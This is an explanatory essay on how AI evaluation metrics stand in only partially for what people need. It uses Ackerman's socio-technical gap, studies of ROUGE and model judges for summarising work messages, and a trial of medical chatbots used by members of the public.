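# Evaluation metrics as partial stand-ins for what people need from AI systems

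## Why an evaluation can represent a human need only in part

Evaluating an AI system means measuring how well it works. Developers use the results to decide what to release, and buyers and regulators use them to decide what to trust. Most evaluations produce a number, which is useful to the extent that it reflects something people need from the system. Even in ordinary use, the number may not show whether that need is met. Suppose a phone app transcribes a fifty-word voicemail and gets forty-nine words right. The app scores 98% on a common measure, the share of correct words. But the one wrong word is a digit in the caller's phone number, so the owner of the phone cannot call back.

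A *use case* is a recurring way of using a system for a purpose, here reading voicemails to return calls. A *socio-requirement*, or simply a need, is something people need from the system in that use case, such as the right number to ring. Word accuracy is a *proxy*, a measurement that stands in for a need too expensive, slow or vague to measure directly. An evaluator judges how good a proxy is by comparing it with a more realistic measure, the *criterion*, such as the share of calls people manage to return. The criterion is usually just a better proxy, since someone can return a call and still have misunderstood what the caller wanted.

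A developer who hears about the wrong digit can change the score to give digits more weight than other words. The developer then finds that names matter too, then the "not" in "do not come before six", and then whether the caller sounded worried. Each change helps, but an influential argument from research on office software holds that there will always be more to change.

### Ackerman's argument

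Ackerman (2000), in *The Intellectual Challenge of CSCW*, reviewed a decade of findings on computer-supported cooperative work, the study of software that people use to work together. The findings agreed that people attend to fine detail, and that the details that matter to them change with the situation. People also routinely handle exceptions in their work, switch between roles, and renegotiate the norms for using a tool while they are using it. Software, by contrast, needs explicit states and rules. Ackerman used the term "social–technical gap" (later writers say *socio-technical gap*) for the distance between what designers know they must support socially and what they can support technically, and he thought this gap was inherent.

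Ackerman's worked example is privacy on the web. The World Wide Web Consortium was then developing a standard called the Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P. A website would declare its privacy practices in a form that browsers could read, and the browser would compare them with preferences its user had set. If the two matched, the visit would go ahead without anyone reading a policy. But to control who learns what, a user would need a rule for every possible recipient and every piece of information, which is in effect an endless table. Grouping the recipients shortens the table but introduces errors. Ackerman might hide his phone number from students and show it to colleagues, then want to give it to one prized honours student for a consultation. People make such switches without announcing them, and often without settling, even for themselves, which role they are in, but a program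 needs the switch made explicit. P3P already had eight dimensions for describing a situation, and its designers had dropped others, such as how long a site might keep the data, as nearly intractable.

Ackerman rejected the explanation that designers simply did not understand social life, because the technical papers of the time discussed its demands in detail and the solutions still fell short. He agreed that people would adapt to the machines to a degree, but objected to letting this happen without anyone deciding that it should. He borrowed an example from the critic Neil Postman that fits benchmark scores rather better than office software. The numerical grading of student papers began with William Farish at Cambridge in 1792 and is now so familiar that hardly anyone notices it is a technology.

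Ackerman considered whether new technology, such as neural networks, might close the gap. Researchers had tried for at least twenty years without success, so he thought it sensible to treat the gap as lasting until someone proved otherwise. This part of his argument has aged the most. Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, can take a plain-language instruction like "give my number to this student only" and usually act on it sensibly. The gap in what systems can do is therefore narrower than it was in 2000.

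The claim still holds almost unchanged for evaluation, because a fair comparison of two systems gives both the same tasks and scores both by the same rule. Somebody has to fix the tasks and the rule in advance, without knowing who will use the system, when, or for what. P3P demanded the same kind of formalisation, and a more capable system does not remove the need for it. Using another language model to do the scoring does not remove it either, since somebody still has to write down what that model should look for.

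Ackerman's remedy was to work with partial solutions and be open about their limits. He borrowed a term from fluid dynamics, *first-order approximations*, for "tractable solutions that partially solve specific problems with known trade-offs". Email, for example, loses much of the context of a conversation but is still extremely successful. For P3P he suggested "privacy critics", small programs that warn the user when, say, a site requests a combination of details that would identify them. The critics neither release nor withhold anything, so the decision about the honours student stays with the person, who has to stay attentive. The word "known" is important in Ackerman's definition because people will take a partial solution for a whole one if nobody has stated its limits.

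### From office software to AI evaluation

Liao and Xiao (2023) extended the argument to language models in their position paper *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*. They considered it urgent because companies build very different applications on the same few general-purpose models (homogenisation), so a single developer's evaluation has to inform many uses that the developer never sees. They asked evaluators to treat their methods as first-order approximations, since every method is a proxy for some socio-requirements and "may only represent one aspect" of them.

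The requirements also change over time. Liao and Xiao cite a review of more than seventy years of evaluation in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Evaluators focused first on how often a machine broke down, later on its speed, then on how well its users performed and how easy they found it, and eventually on how using it felt. A measure that captured everything evaluators looked for in the first period would miss most of what they looked for in the last.

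The framework has a forerunner in research on explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wanted to test whether a system can explain itself to people in terms they understand, a quality for which no answer key exists. They distinguished three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded:** real people do the real task. Doctors make diagnoses with the help of the explanations, and the researcher sees whether they catch more errors.
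- **Human-grounded:** people do a simplified task. Lay participants might read an explanation and an input, then try to predict the system's output.
- **Functionally grounded:** no people take part. The researcher computes a formal stand-in for a good explanation, such as how few variables the model relies on.

Each level on the list costs less than the one above it. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the cheapest level was most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model being evaluated, but they also allowed it when a method was immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. They left open which proxies suit which applications.

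They also distinguished uncertainty from *incompleteness*, which explains why more testing does not fix a bad proxy. An evaluator can quantify uncertainty, such as the margin of error from a small sample. Incompleteness means that the problem statement leaves something out, which produces a bias of unknown size. Their example is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control and ignores how likely patients are to stick to the treatment. In the same way, testing the app on ten thousand more voicemails would measure its word accuracy very precisely, but its developer would still not know how many people can call back.

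Liao and Xiao noticed that the three levels combine two separate simplifications. *Context realism* is how closely the test resembles the conditions of use, and *requirement realism* is how closely the thing scored resembles what the people involved need. The two can vary independently. Replacing studio recordings with real messages left on noisy streets improves context realism, but if every word still counts equally, requirement realism doesn't change. Keeping the studio recordings but scoring only names and phone numbers improves requirement realism without changing context realism.

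The table places the common methods on both dimensions, following Liao and Xiao's discussion. They call their own mapping coarse. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A *simulated user* is a language model instructed to play the person who talks to the system.

| Method | Context realism | Requirement realism | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark, generic accuracy score | Low | Low | Little; often free software |
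| Benchmark tied to a scenario, several metrics | Better, if the scenario is a real use case | Better, if the metrics reflect real needs | Little to run, more to design |
| Human ratings, generic questions | Low | Middling | Recruiting and training raters |
| Human ratings, with the use case described | Middling | Middling or better | The same, plus research into the use case |
| Simulated users | Middling, varies widely | Middling, varies widely | Data from real users to check the simulation |
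| Controlled study with real users | High | High | Participants' and researchers' time |
| Field study | Highest | Potentially highest | The most of all |

The second row describes HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a large collection of benchmarks that labels each one with a task, a subject domain and a language, and reports six measures besides accuracy, such as robustness and bias. Liao and Xiao welcomed HELM but objected that its scenarios came from the tasks that language researchers happen to study. They wanted scenarios and metrics that start from what people do and need. Reporting every metric for every use would not help much, because practitioners would still have to know which ones matter for their work.

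A human rater can judge several qualities of a generated text at once, which is why human ratings are regarded as the gold standard. But raters who answer generic questions ("is this text fluent?") lack the context to judge some needs, such as whether a summary of work messages helps its reader reply to the messages. Describing the situation to raters first is an easy improvement that Liao and Xiao borrow from survey research.

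They are more guarded about simulated users. Their model is the practice in human-computer interaction, where researchers have long simulated users to test designs cheaply. That practice is to base the simulation on studies of actual users, check it against data from them, and state which parts of real interaction it leaves out.

### What realism costs

Field studies rank highest on both dimensions, yet automatic metrics remain the dominant practice in AI. Much of the reason is the money and time that field studies take. Researchers have to find participants, train them and analyse what they did. Participants bear a burden too, from inconvenience to ethical risk where a faulty system could hurt them.

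Researchers want evidence that generalises across people, precise measurements, and a realistic situation. The psychologist Joseph McGrath argued in 1995 that no study can maximise all three at once, even in principle, so a larger budget would not remove the trade-off (page reproduced in Mutlu's course slides, *Methodological Choices*). A laboratory experiment gains precision by controlling everything except the factor under study, but that control makes the situation less natural and narrows the range of people the findings cover. A field study keeps the situation natural but gives up control, so its measurements are less precise and its results may hold only for the place studied. A well-designed sample survey covers many kinds of people, but it asks questions out of context and can measure only a few behaviours.

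Watching one sales team use the voicemail app for a month would produce very realistic evidence about that team but weak evidence about pensioners. It would also be hard to choose between two apps this way, because two teams in two different months differ in more than their software. Measuring word accuracy on a fixed set of recordings is exact and repeatable, and it tests both apps on the same material. McGrath concluded that every research strategy is flawed and that the flaws differ, which is a reason to combine methods.

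Liao and Xiao accept evaluation methods that need few resources early in development, where the aim is to discard bad options, and in academic work that introduces a new algorithm. They think an organisation that puts a system into wide use cannot justify relying on these methods alone. They also want studies that need more resources to inform those that need fewer. A field study would show which needs matter, and designers of ratings and automatic metrics would then try to approximate those needs and check the result against the field data.

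### Should evaluators measure general ability instead?

The main alternative to evaluating individual use cases is to measure general capabilities such as reasoning or mathematical skill. Kearns (2025) makes the case well in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis that is otherwise critical of benchmarks. He observes that users and policymakers care about whether a system can do mathematics, not about any particular test, because that ability determines whether it can file taxes, price insurance or teach children. Nobody can run a field study for every use of a general-purpose model, and a capability that carries over between uses would make most of those studies unnecessary. Kearns describes some evidence of carry-over from Ruan and colleagues (2024), who compressed seven benchmark scores for each of 77 models into three numbers. Those numbers predicted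 results on more complex tasks better than the models' size or training computation did.

Measuring a capability raises the problem of *construct validity*, the degree to which a score supports claims about the quality that its makers say it measures. Psychologists, who face the same problem when they measure intelligence and personality, check it partly through correlations. Measures of the same quality should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of different qualities (discriminant validity). In Kearns's example, a model that does well on one mathematics benchmark should do well on another, and scores on the two should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. If all the scores correlate equally, they give no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

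Kearns hopes that many imperfect benchmarks together can give a sound estimate, since errors peculiar to each should average out. But averaging only reduces errors that differ between benchmarks, so it can't make up for a part of the need that all of them leave out. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) also questions whether averaging is enough, and proposes that researchers set out a theory of which capabilities ought to go together (a "nomological network") and then check whether the scores fit it.

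Liao and Xiao call it problematic, "even irresponsible", to organise the field around general-capability constructs without looking at how models operate in real settings, where they affect people in ways that human intelligence does not. They argue that the comparison with school tests works against the general-capability view. Education researchers validate a standardised test by how well it predicts success in later study and work, and critics still say the tests serve people with unusual paths badly.

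This reply contains a larger concession than its tone suggests. If a general score did predict whether people's needs are met in some use case, it would be a good proxy there by Liao and Xiao's own standard. So the disagreement is largely about the evidence on whether benchmarks measure the distinct abilities they are named after, and whether their scores predict anything beyond other scores.

Recent work bears mostly on distinctness. Its usual tool is factor analysis, which treats each benchmark score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus error. For benchmark *i* and *k* abilities,

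x_i = L_i1·f_1 + … + L_ik·f_k + e_i,

where the f terms are a model's hidden abilities (the factors), the L terms state how strongly the benchmark depends on each of them, and e_i is error. When one factor accounts for most of the variation, the benchmarks are largely measuring one thing. That is the common result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor with 75% of the variance. Kearns, working with nineteen reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard, found a dominant factor with 72% of the variance that the tasks share.

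It is less clear what that factor is. In Kearns's data it tracks model size, which accounts for a little under half of its variation, and he suspects it is mostly a stand-in for size. His alternative analysis lets size influence the hidden abilities and replaces the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped one. The big factor then splits into three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But a version with the S-shaped relation and no size term gave almost the same three shares, so the split may be due more to the shape of the curve than to the treatment of size. The number of abilities an analyst finds evidently depends on modelling choices.

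Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed twelve benchmarks from a leaderboard of frontier models. Four were "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use, and Zhu tested whether they measure a separate ability. Only 96 model configurations had scores on all twelve. Factor analysis found no separate economic ability. The leading factor rose with release date, and removing the date trend cut its share of the common variance from 74.5% to about 60%. Some of the apparent general ability therefore reflects newer models scoring higher across the benchmarks, which is of little help to a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month.

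In a second test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Three factors predicted the hidden scores better than one general index, by a margin worth roughly 4% of their variance. The three factors did better with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. A single index therefore loses some information, though not much, and the loss was not limited to the economic benchmarks. These results give decent support for using general measures to summarize other benchmarks. They do not show how well those measures represent people's needs, because the hidden scores always come from another benchmark and Zhu places real economic impact outside the study's scope.

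A benchmark's label can be a poor guide to what it measures, and many builders never check it. A review of 445 benchmarks, cited by Zhu, found any evidence of construct validity for only about half. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, and compared how they rank the models. Capability benchmarks distinguished poorly between concepts. For example, rankings on a reasoning benchmark often agreed as closely with rankings on a knowledge benchmark as with those on other reasoning benchmarks. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, though Desai and colleagues caution that two benchmarks can reasonably define a word like "bias" differently. In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement better than a shared concept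 did.

BBQ is a set of questions about people from different social groups, and its accuracy score is supposed to measure bias. But its ranking of models agreed more closely with rankings from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model, so buyers may mistake a measure of reasoning for evidence of fairness.

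## Summaries of work messages: matching a reference text

Liao and Xiao give the example of a language model that summarises someone's emails and chats so that the person can reply to them, as many products already do. They suggest that the summary needs to cover the important points, be easy to understand, and help the reader write the next message, which they call *actionability*. They don't list truth as a need, but a summary with a false deadline still fails two of these needs, because it omits the real deadline and the reader will base their reply on the wrong day.

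The easy way to score such a summary is to compare it with a reference, a summary that a person wrote beforehand. The usual tool is still ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. *Complex Question Answering* (2014) describes it as a family of measures that count the units two texts share, such as words or word sequences. *References Matter* (2025) surveyed summarisation papers from recent language-technology conferences and found ROUGE in 79% of them.

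### Counting shared words

Suppose a thread of messages has this reference summary: "The client moved the deadline to Friday; Ana must send the budget." The simplest version of the measure, ROUGE-1, ignores word order and punctuation and counts the words that a summary shares with the reference. Precision is the number of shared words divided by the length of the summary. Recall is the same number divided by the length of the reference. The usual score combines them:

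F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Summary A reads "The client moved the deadline to Monday; Ana must send the budget." Eleven of its twelve words match the reference, which also has twelve words, so precision, recall and F1 are all 11/12, or about 0.92.

Summary B reads "Ana, send the budget by Friday, the new client deadline." Every word except "by" and "new" appears in the reference. Precision is 8/10, recall is 8/12, and F1 is about 0.73.

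The misleading summary scores higher by a clear margin. Versions of ROUGE that account for word order make the result worse. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words and gives A 0.82 and B 0.20. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and gives A 0.92 and B 0.36. Both versions penalise summary B for opening with what Ana has to do, even though that is useful to someone about to reply.

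A second reference worded like B would have given B full marks, but most summarisation datasets have only one reference per document. Nobody evaluates a system on one sentence, but the choice of reference still matters a great deal. *References Matter* took collections in which several people had summarised the same document and scored each person's summary against the others. In a news collection with eleven references per article, the average ROUGE-L score was about 28 out of 100, although people had written all of these texts to be good summaries. For a typical article, the ROUGE-1 scores of the human summaries spanned about 35 points, while those of the systems being compared spanned less than 20. When the researchers ranked the same systems using a different single reference each time, the ROUGE rankings agreed only weakly or moderately.

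### The successors of word matching

Researchers have developed several alternatives. The table compares them with the three needs.

| Measure | Coverage | Ease of understanding | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | Partly, if the wording is similar | No | No |
| Similarity of meaning | Partly, in any wording | No | No |
| Factual-consistency check | Catches false points, not missing ones | No | Only by catching false points |
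| Generic human ratings | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
| Ratings with the situation described | Yes | Yes | As far as the rater can imagine the reader |
| Model judge | If the instructions ask for it | If the instructions ask for it | If the instructions describe the reader, and then unreliably |

BERTScore is the best-known measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in its context, and the score depends on how closely the numbers for one text match those for the other. This should raise the score of Summary B, whose unmatched words are harmless. But it also raises the score of Summary A, because "Monday" and "Friday" occur in much the same sentences and so have similar numbers. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) tested a related weakness on legal text, where people rated how well one sentence preserved the meaning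 of another. BERTScore was higher than the human rating in 82% of cases. This may be partly because BERTScore values tend to cluster near the top of the scale, but an evaluator who read them as ratings of preserved meaning would still be too lenient.

Factual-consistency checks compare the summary with the original messages, so they need no reference. Some split the summary into small claims and look for support for each one. Others test whether sentences in the messages imply the sentences in the summary. A good check would reject A because of the Monday claim. It would pass B if the messages make clear that the client expects the budget on Friday, and might flag it otherwise. But it would also pass "The client wrote about a deadline", which is true but of no use to Ana.

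A human rater who reads the messages will notice the wrong day too, but the rating questions affect what else the rater notices. In *Policies and Evaluation for Online Meeting Summarization* (2025), two annotators read part of a meeting transcript and rated summaries from 1 to 5 for adequacy (whether they captured the major topics), fluency and relevance. The instructions don't specify a reader or purpose, so a summary that tells Ana what to do next has no advantage over one that only reports the discussion.

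A rater who has read a description of the situation knows that Ana has ten minutes to answer the client and can see why the request should come first. The rater still has to guess what Ana already knows, and does not have to write the reply.

A *model judge* is a language model that grades another system's output. Model judges are popular because they can work from either kind of instruction and cost much less than human raters. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier findings that judges are influenced by the order of two candidates, reward style over substance, favour their own text, and give the same text different scores on different runs.

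### HELM and the choice of metrics

If every measure misses something, an evaluator might report many of them. HELM, the benchmark collection that Liao and Xiao discussed, takes this approach. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) combined sixteen core scenarios with seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It measured 98 of the 112 combinations.

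Their reason was that earlier benchmarks put accuracy first and left other qualities to separate datasets, which hid the trade-offs. In one of their tests, on a set of questions about stories, the third most accurate model's score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the researchers disturbed the input with changes such as typos. A drop like this matters to anyone who wants to summarise office chat, which often contains typos.

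The extra metrics did not fix the evaluation of summarisation. HELM used two standard news collections, and Liang and colleagues concluded that automated scores on them largely failed to reflect the differences in quality the researchers had observed between models.

Ana's case bears out Liao and Xiao's objection that metrics should start from users' needs. Robustness to typos and speed probably matter to her, toxicity rarely will, and none of the seven metrics measures whether a summary helps her to reply. In HELM's defence, the builders of a public benchmark cannot know every application, and Liang and colleagues devote a whole section to the scenarios and metrics they left out. That is close to the openness Ackerman asked for. It is a reasonable defence of a tool for comparing models in general, but it does not help a company that knows its users and still borrows HELM's metrics. (HELM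 is now in maintenance mode, and Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* points users who need active support to other frameworks.)

*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) bases its evaluation on what the work requires. The system takes notes on support conversations for the staff who handle them. Its completeness score averages the answers to three yes-or-no questions about whether the notes state the customer's issue, the agent's commitments, and the solutions the agent provided. Three similar questions cover whether the notes report these things truthfully. The developers kept these offline scores separate from online metrics, which measure how well the notes work in daily operation.

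A similar checklist for Ana's thread might include the correct deadline, person and task. Summary A gets two of the three right and Summary B gets all three, so B now correctly ranks above A. However, somebody has to work out what belongs on the list for each kind of message, and the list does not measure how easy the summary is to read.

### Agreement with human readers

Researchers usually check a summary metric by comparing it with human ratings. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) collected five ratings per summary and found that they correlated weakly with ROUGE. *FFCI* (2020) found that both ROUGE and BERTScore correlated poorly with a summary's faithfulness to its source. Poor reference summaries are part of the problem. In *SummEval* (2020), people gave low ratings to many reference summaries from a standard news collection because the summaries contained hyperlinks and click-bait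 for other articles.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, showed how much the quality of the references matters. They compared metrics with human ratings of ten language models and two specialised systems, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. In one news collection, ROUGE-L had a tau of 0.72 with human ratings of relevance. In another, where raters judged only 37% of the references faithful to their articles, its tau with ratings of faithfulness was −0.27. BERTScore had almost the same results (0.70 and −0.23), so its better way of matching did little to make up for bad references.

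Matching a reference text has become even less informative as models have improved. *HELMET* (2024) found that ROUGE-L gave a small open model about the same scores as GPT-4o, then a leading model, on summaries of long documents. Using a language model to compare each summary with a reference clearly separated the two. *References Matter* collected new human ratings of summaries by four language models, covering 48 documents from twelve genres. For individual summaries, reference-based metrics correlated weakly or not at all with these ratings, and less than they had for the older systems in SummEval. Adding more references, which had helped with the older systems, no longer did.

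*LLM-ReSum* (2026) has the widest comparison of recent metrics, testing fourteen of them on seven datasets. Factual-consistency checks agreed best with people on consistency, with a tau of 0.65 on news and 0.70 on scientific papers. ROUGE-L reached 0.55 on news but failed badly on long documents. Model judges assessed language quality better than the conventional metrics did, and no conventional metric was reliable across subjects and lengths. Figures like these are hard to compare between studies because researchers validate metrics on different tasks, with different statistics and with human judgments of varying quality, as *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) points out. That review also covers an earlier survey in which model judges correlated with people better than older metrics did, but only at a low to moderate level.

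Haldar and colleagues compared expert ratings of 320 news summaries with scores from two model judges, versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 that anyone can download. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for systematic disagreement. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but for fluency it was −0.42 for one judge and −0.11 for the other.

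The fluency result may have arisen because the instructions asked for text without formatting problems and all the summaries in the collection are in lower case. Haldar and colleagues also trained simple statistical models to predict the expert ratings from the judges' internal activity, and these reached alphas of 0.56 and 0.60 for fluency. So a judge's scores can be poor even when the model has processed the relevant information, and an evaluator who sees low agreement should suspect the instructions and scoring procedure as well as the judge model.

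Model judges seem more reliable when they compare whole groups of summaries. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers to rate summaries by humans and five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on several qualities separately. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude scored slightly higher for coherence. When the five models judged summaries other than their own, they also preferred the human ones on content, but this preference weakened or reversed on form.

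Liu and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies, which asked only which summary was better, often found that models had caught up with people. Raters asked a single overall question can prefer a smoother summary even if it contains less. In their own study, though, raters ranked the human summaries higher overall, so an overall question does not always hide the difference. The raters in *References Matter* tended to score the models' summaries above the human ones. Whether human or machine summaries are better evidently depends on the documents and the raters.

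None of these ratings came from someone who needed the summary. Two studies come closer, and they seem to contradict each other.

In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025) built a model judge for meeting summaries and gave it a profile of the intended reader's role, knowledge and goals. Six trained annotators rated 48 summaries for how badly any errors would affect that reader. The judge's severity ratings correlated with the annotators' at 0.70 to 0.81 (Spearman's rho, another rank correlation). The correlation was highest for goal alignment, the quality nearest to actionability.

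Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, recruited 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, who asked questions from their own work. Two language models summarised the ten most relevant research abstracts for each question, once with the volunteer's profile and once without. The volunteer then chose between the summaries in pairs, or rejected both. Across 140 questions and 420 comparisons, no metric agreed with the volunteers much better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.03 to 0.17 for the traditional metrics and from −0.18 to 0.16 for two model judges. Two measures that used the volunteer's profile did no better, at −0.15 to −0.09.

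Some of these results understate how well the metrics can perform. ROUGE compared the summaries with only the titles of the retrieved papers, which make a poor reference summary. The judges, Llama 3.3 and the small Prometheus model, were well behind the best models of 2026. Llama had also written half of the summaries, and readers preferred the other model's work in 73% of direct first-round contests. If Llama favoured its own text, as model judges often do, that alone would push its agreement with readers below zero.

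Kirstein and colleagues' annotators assessed errors on behalf of a reader described to them, whereas Cachola's volunteers chose between summaries that might both have been acceptable, and they knew things about themselves that no profile contained. Cachola and colleagues suspect that their profile-based measures failed because they relied on a model's estimate of what the reader needed and ignored what the reader already knew. One plausible reading of both studies is that a model judge can apply a description of a need roughly as well as an outside person can, but the description misses much of what decides the reader's choice. This remains a hypothesis because the two studies used different judges and tasks. Testing it for Ana would require measuring her replies, and neither study measured replies.

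### Where word matching is still good enough

Word matching is modestly useful for catching regressions, which are changes that accidentally make a system worse. A team can run ROUGE on a few hundred stored threads after every change to its summariser. The test costs almost nothing and gives the same result if nothing has changed.

There is evidence that ROUGE can detect large faults. Cachola and colleagues added up to five unrelated sentences to existing summaries, one at a time. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L fell at every step, while the model judges' scores changed inconsistently. An update to a summariser might do similar damage by making it copy in email signatures or text from another thread. Zhang and colleagues found that when two language models differed by more than 0.05 in ROUGE-L, the higher-scoring one usually had better human ratings. But ROUGE-L ranked older specialised systems above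 language models that people preferred. It is therefore safer for comparing two versions of one summariser than for choosing between different kinds of system.

The test will miss small, serious faults. Suppose an update makes the summariser get the day wrong in one message out of ten, and the summaries are otherwise perfect and about as long as Summary A. Each error lowers a summary's score by 1/12 of a point, so the average falls by less than 0.01, far below the difference that Zhang and colleagues found meaningful. The test can also raise false alarms. An update that made the summariser write like Summary B, with the request first, would lower the score sharply and probably please Ana. A large drop is a good reason to read some of the new summaries before going further. The team needs to check dates and names separately against the original messages to catch the wrong days.

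## Medical advice to the public: exam questions and tests of the model alone

A medical exam question has one right answer that experts have agreed on, so it avoids the main weakness of a reference summary. Language models now score close to full marks on medical licensing exam questions, and some journalists have taken those scores as a sign that chatbots could do a doctor's job.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a terrible headache needs to end up in the right place, whether that is bed, a doctor's surgery or a hospital. Accuracy on medical exams measures this only indirectly. A closer test gives the model a full description of the patient and asks where the patient should go. Neither test includes the person who has to describe the symptoms, make sense of the reply and decide what to do.

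### A trial with members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested models with members of the public using them. (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks that Zhu cites.) Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about fairly common conditions, from a cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each scenario until they all agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and their combined lists became the answer key for conditions.

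Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through one or two medical scenarios, written as though the reader had the symptoms. They chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

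Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios and the same two questions directly to the models. In another test, a language model played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
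| Control group | Better than people using the models | No significant difference from people using the models |

People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. A difference of that size would raise a success rate of one in three to about 47%. They were also more likely to name a condition the doctors had marked as dangerous. None of the three models made a significant difference to how often people chose the right course of action. Across all groups, 43% of the choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

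The study's best-known result, the drop from 94.9% to under 34.5%, probably overstates the harm. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours answers that name more conditions. Participants named only 1.33 on average, and some may have understood more than they wrote down. The scoring rule can't explain why the control group did better, since it applied to everyone.

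The choice of where to seek care matters more to a patient than the name of the illness. On that choice, the gap between the models alone and the people using them was much smaller, at about 12 points, because the models alone chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. For Llama 3, the gap was not statistically significant.

The comparison is still unusually informative about context realism. The scenarios, questions and scoring rules stayed the same, and the main change was that the model received the scenario through a person instead of directly. People were better at identifying what was wrong when they didn't use the models, whereas a developer who had tested only the models would have expected them to help.

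### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions mentioned by the models. GPT-4o mentioned one in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The average is about 26 percentage points lower than when the models were tested alone. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition less often still, by at least another 34 points.

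To understand the first loss, the researchers read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the opening message gave only part of the relevant information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The participant had just read all of these details, but someone without medical training can't easily tell which ones matter, and the researchers had deliberately included some that didn't.

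The models made mistakes too. One recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and then, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. Others focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words, it told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues present this pair of transcripts as evidence that the models respond inconsistently to similar messages. But only the second person said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign. A doctor would ask about the onset, whereas an exam question would already include it.

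The second loss happened after the model had given useful advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were on the list, so participants chose among the suggestions only slightly better than they would have at random. Some relied on the model's manner, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A few did better, including one who corrected the model's misunderstanding and got the right answer.

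### Whether cheaper tests would have predicted this

MedQA, the most widely used medical benchmark, takes its questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected the 236 questions that involved conditions from their scenarios and compared each model's accuracy on them with the success rate of people who had used that model for the matching scenario. The exam score was higher in 56 of the 60 comparisons, which covered three models, ten scenarios and two kinds of answer. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

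The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so a developer could not estimate how users would do by subtracting a fixed amount from the exam score. The evidence for this lack of correlation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. Some scenarios had very few matching questions (six for tinnitus, ten for bleeding around the brain), so a single question could change the exam score a lot and hide a real relationship. Three models are also too few to tell whether a model with better exam results generally helps its users more.

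The simulated patients were meant to be a more realistic test. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to describe the symptoms in everyday language, keep its messages short and invent nothing. It then answered the same two questions as the human participants. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, almost the same as the models alone, so the simulation showed no loss on that measure. They were right about conditions 60.7% of the time, which was closer to the human result but still far above it.

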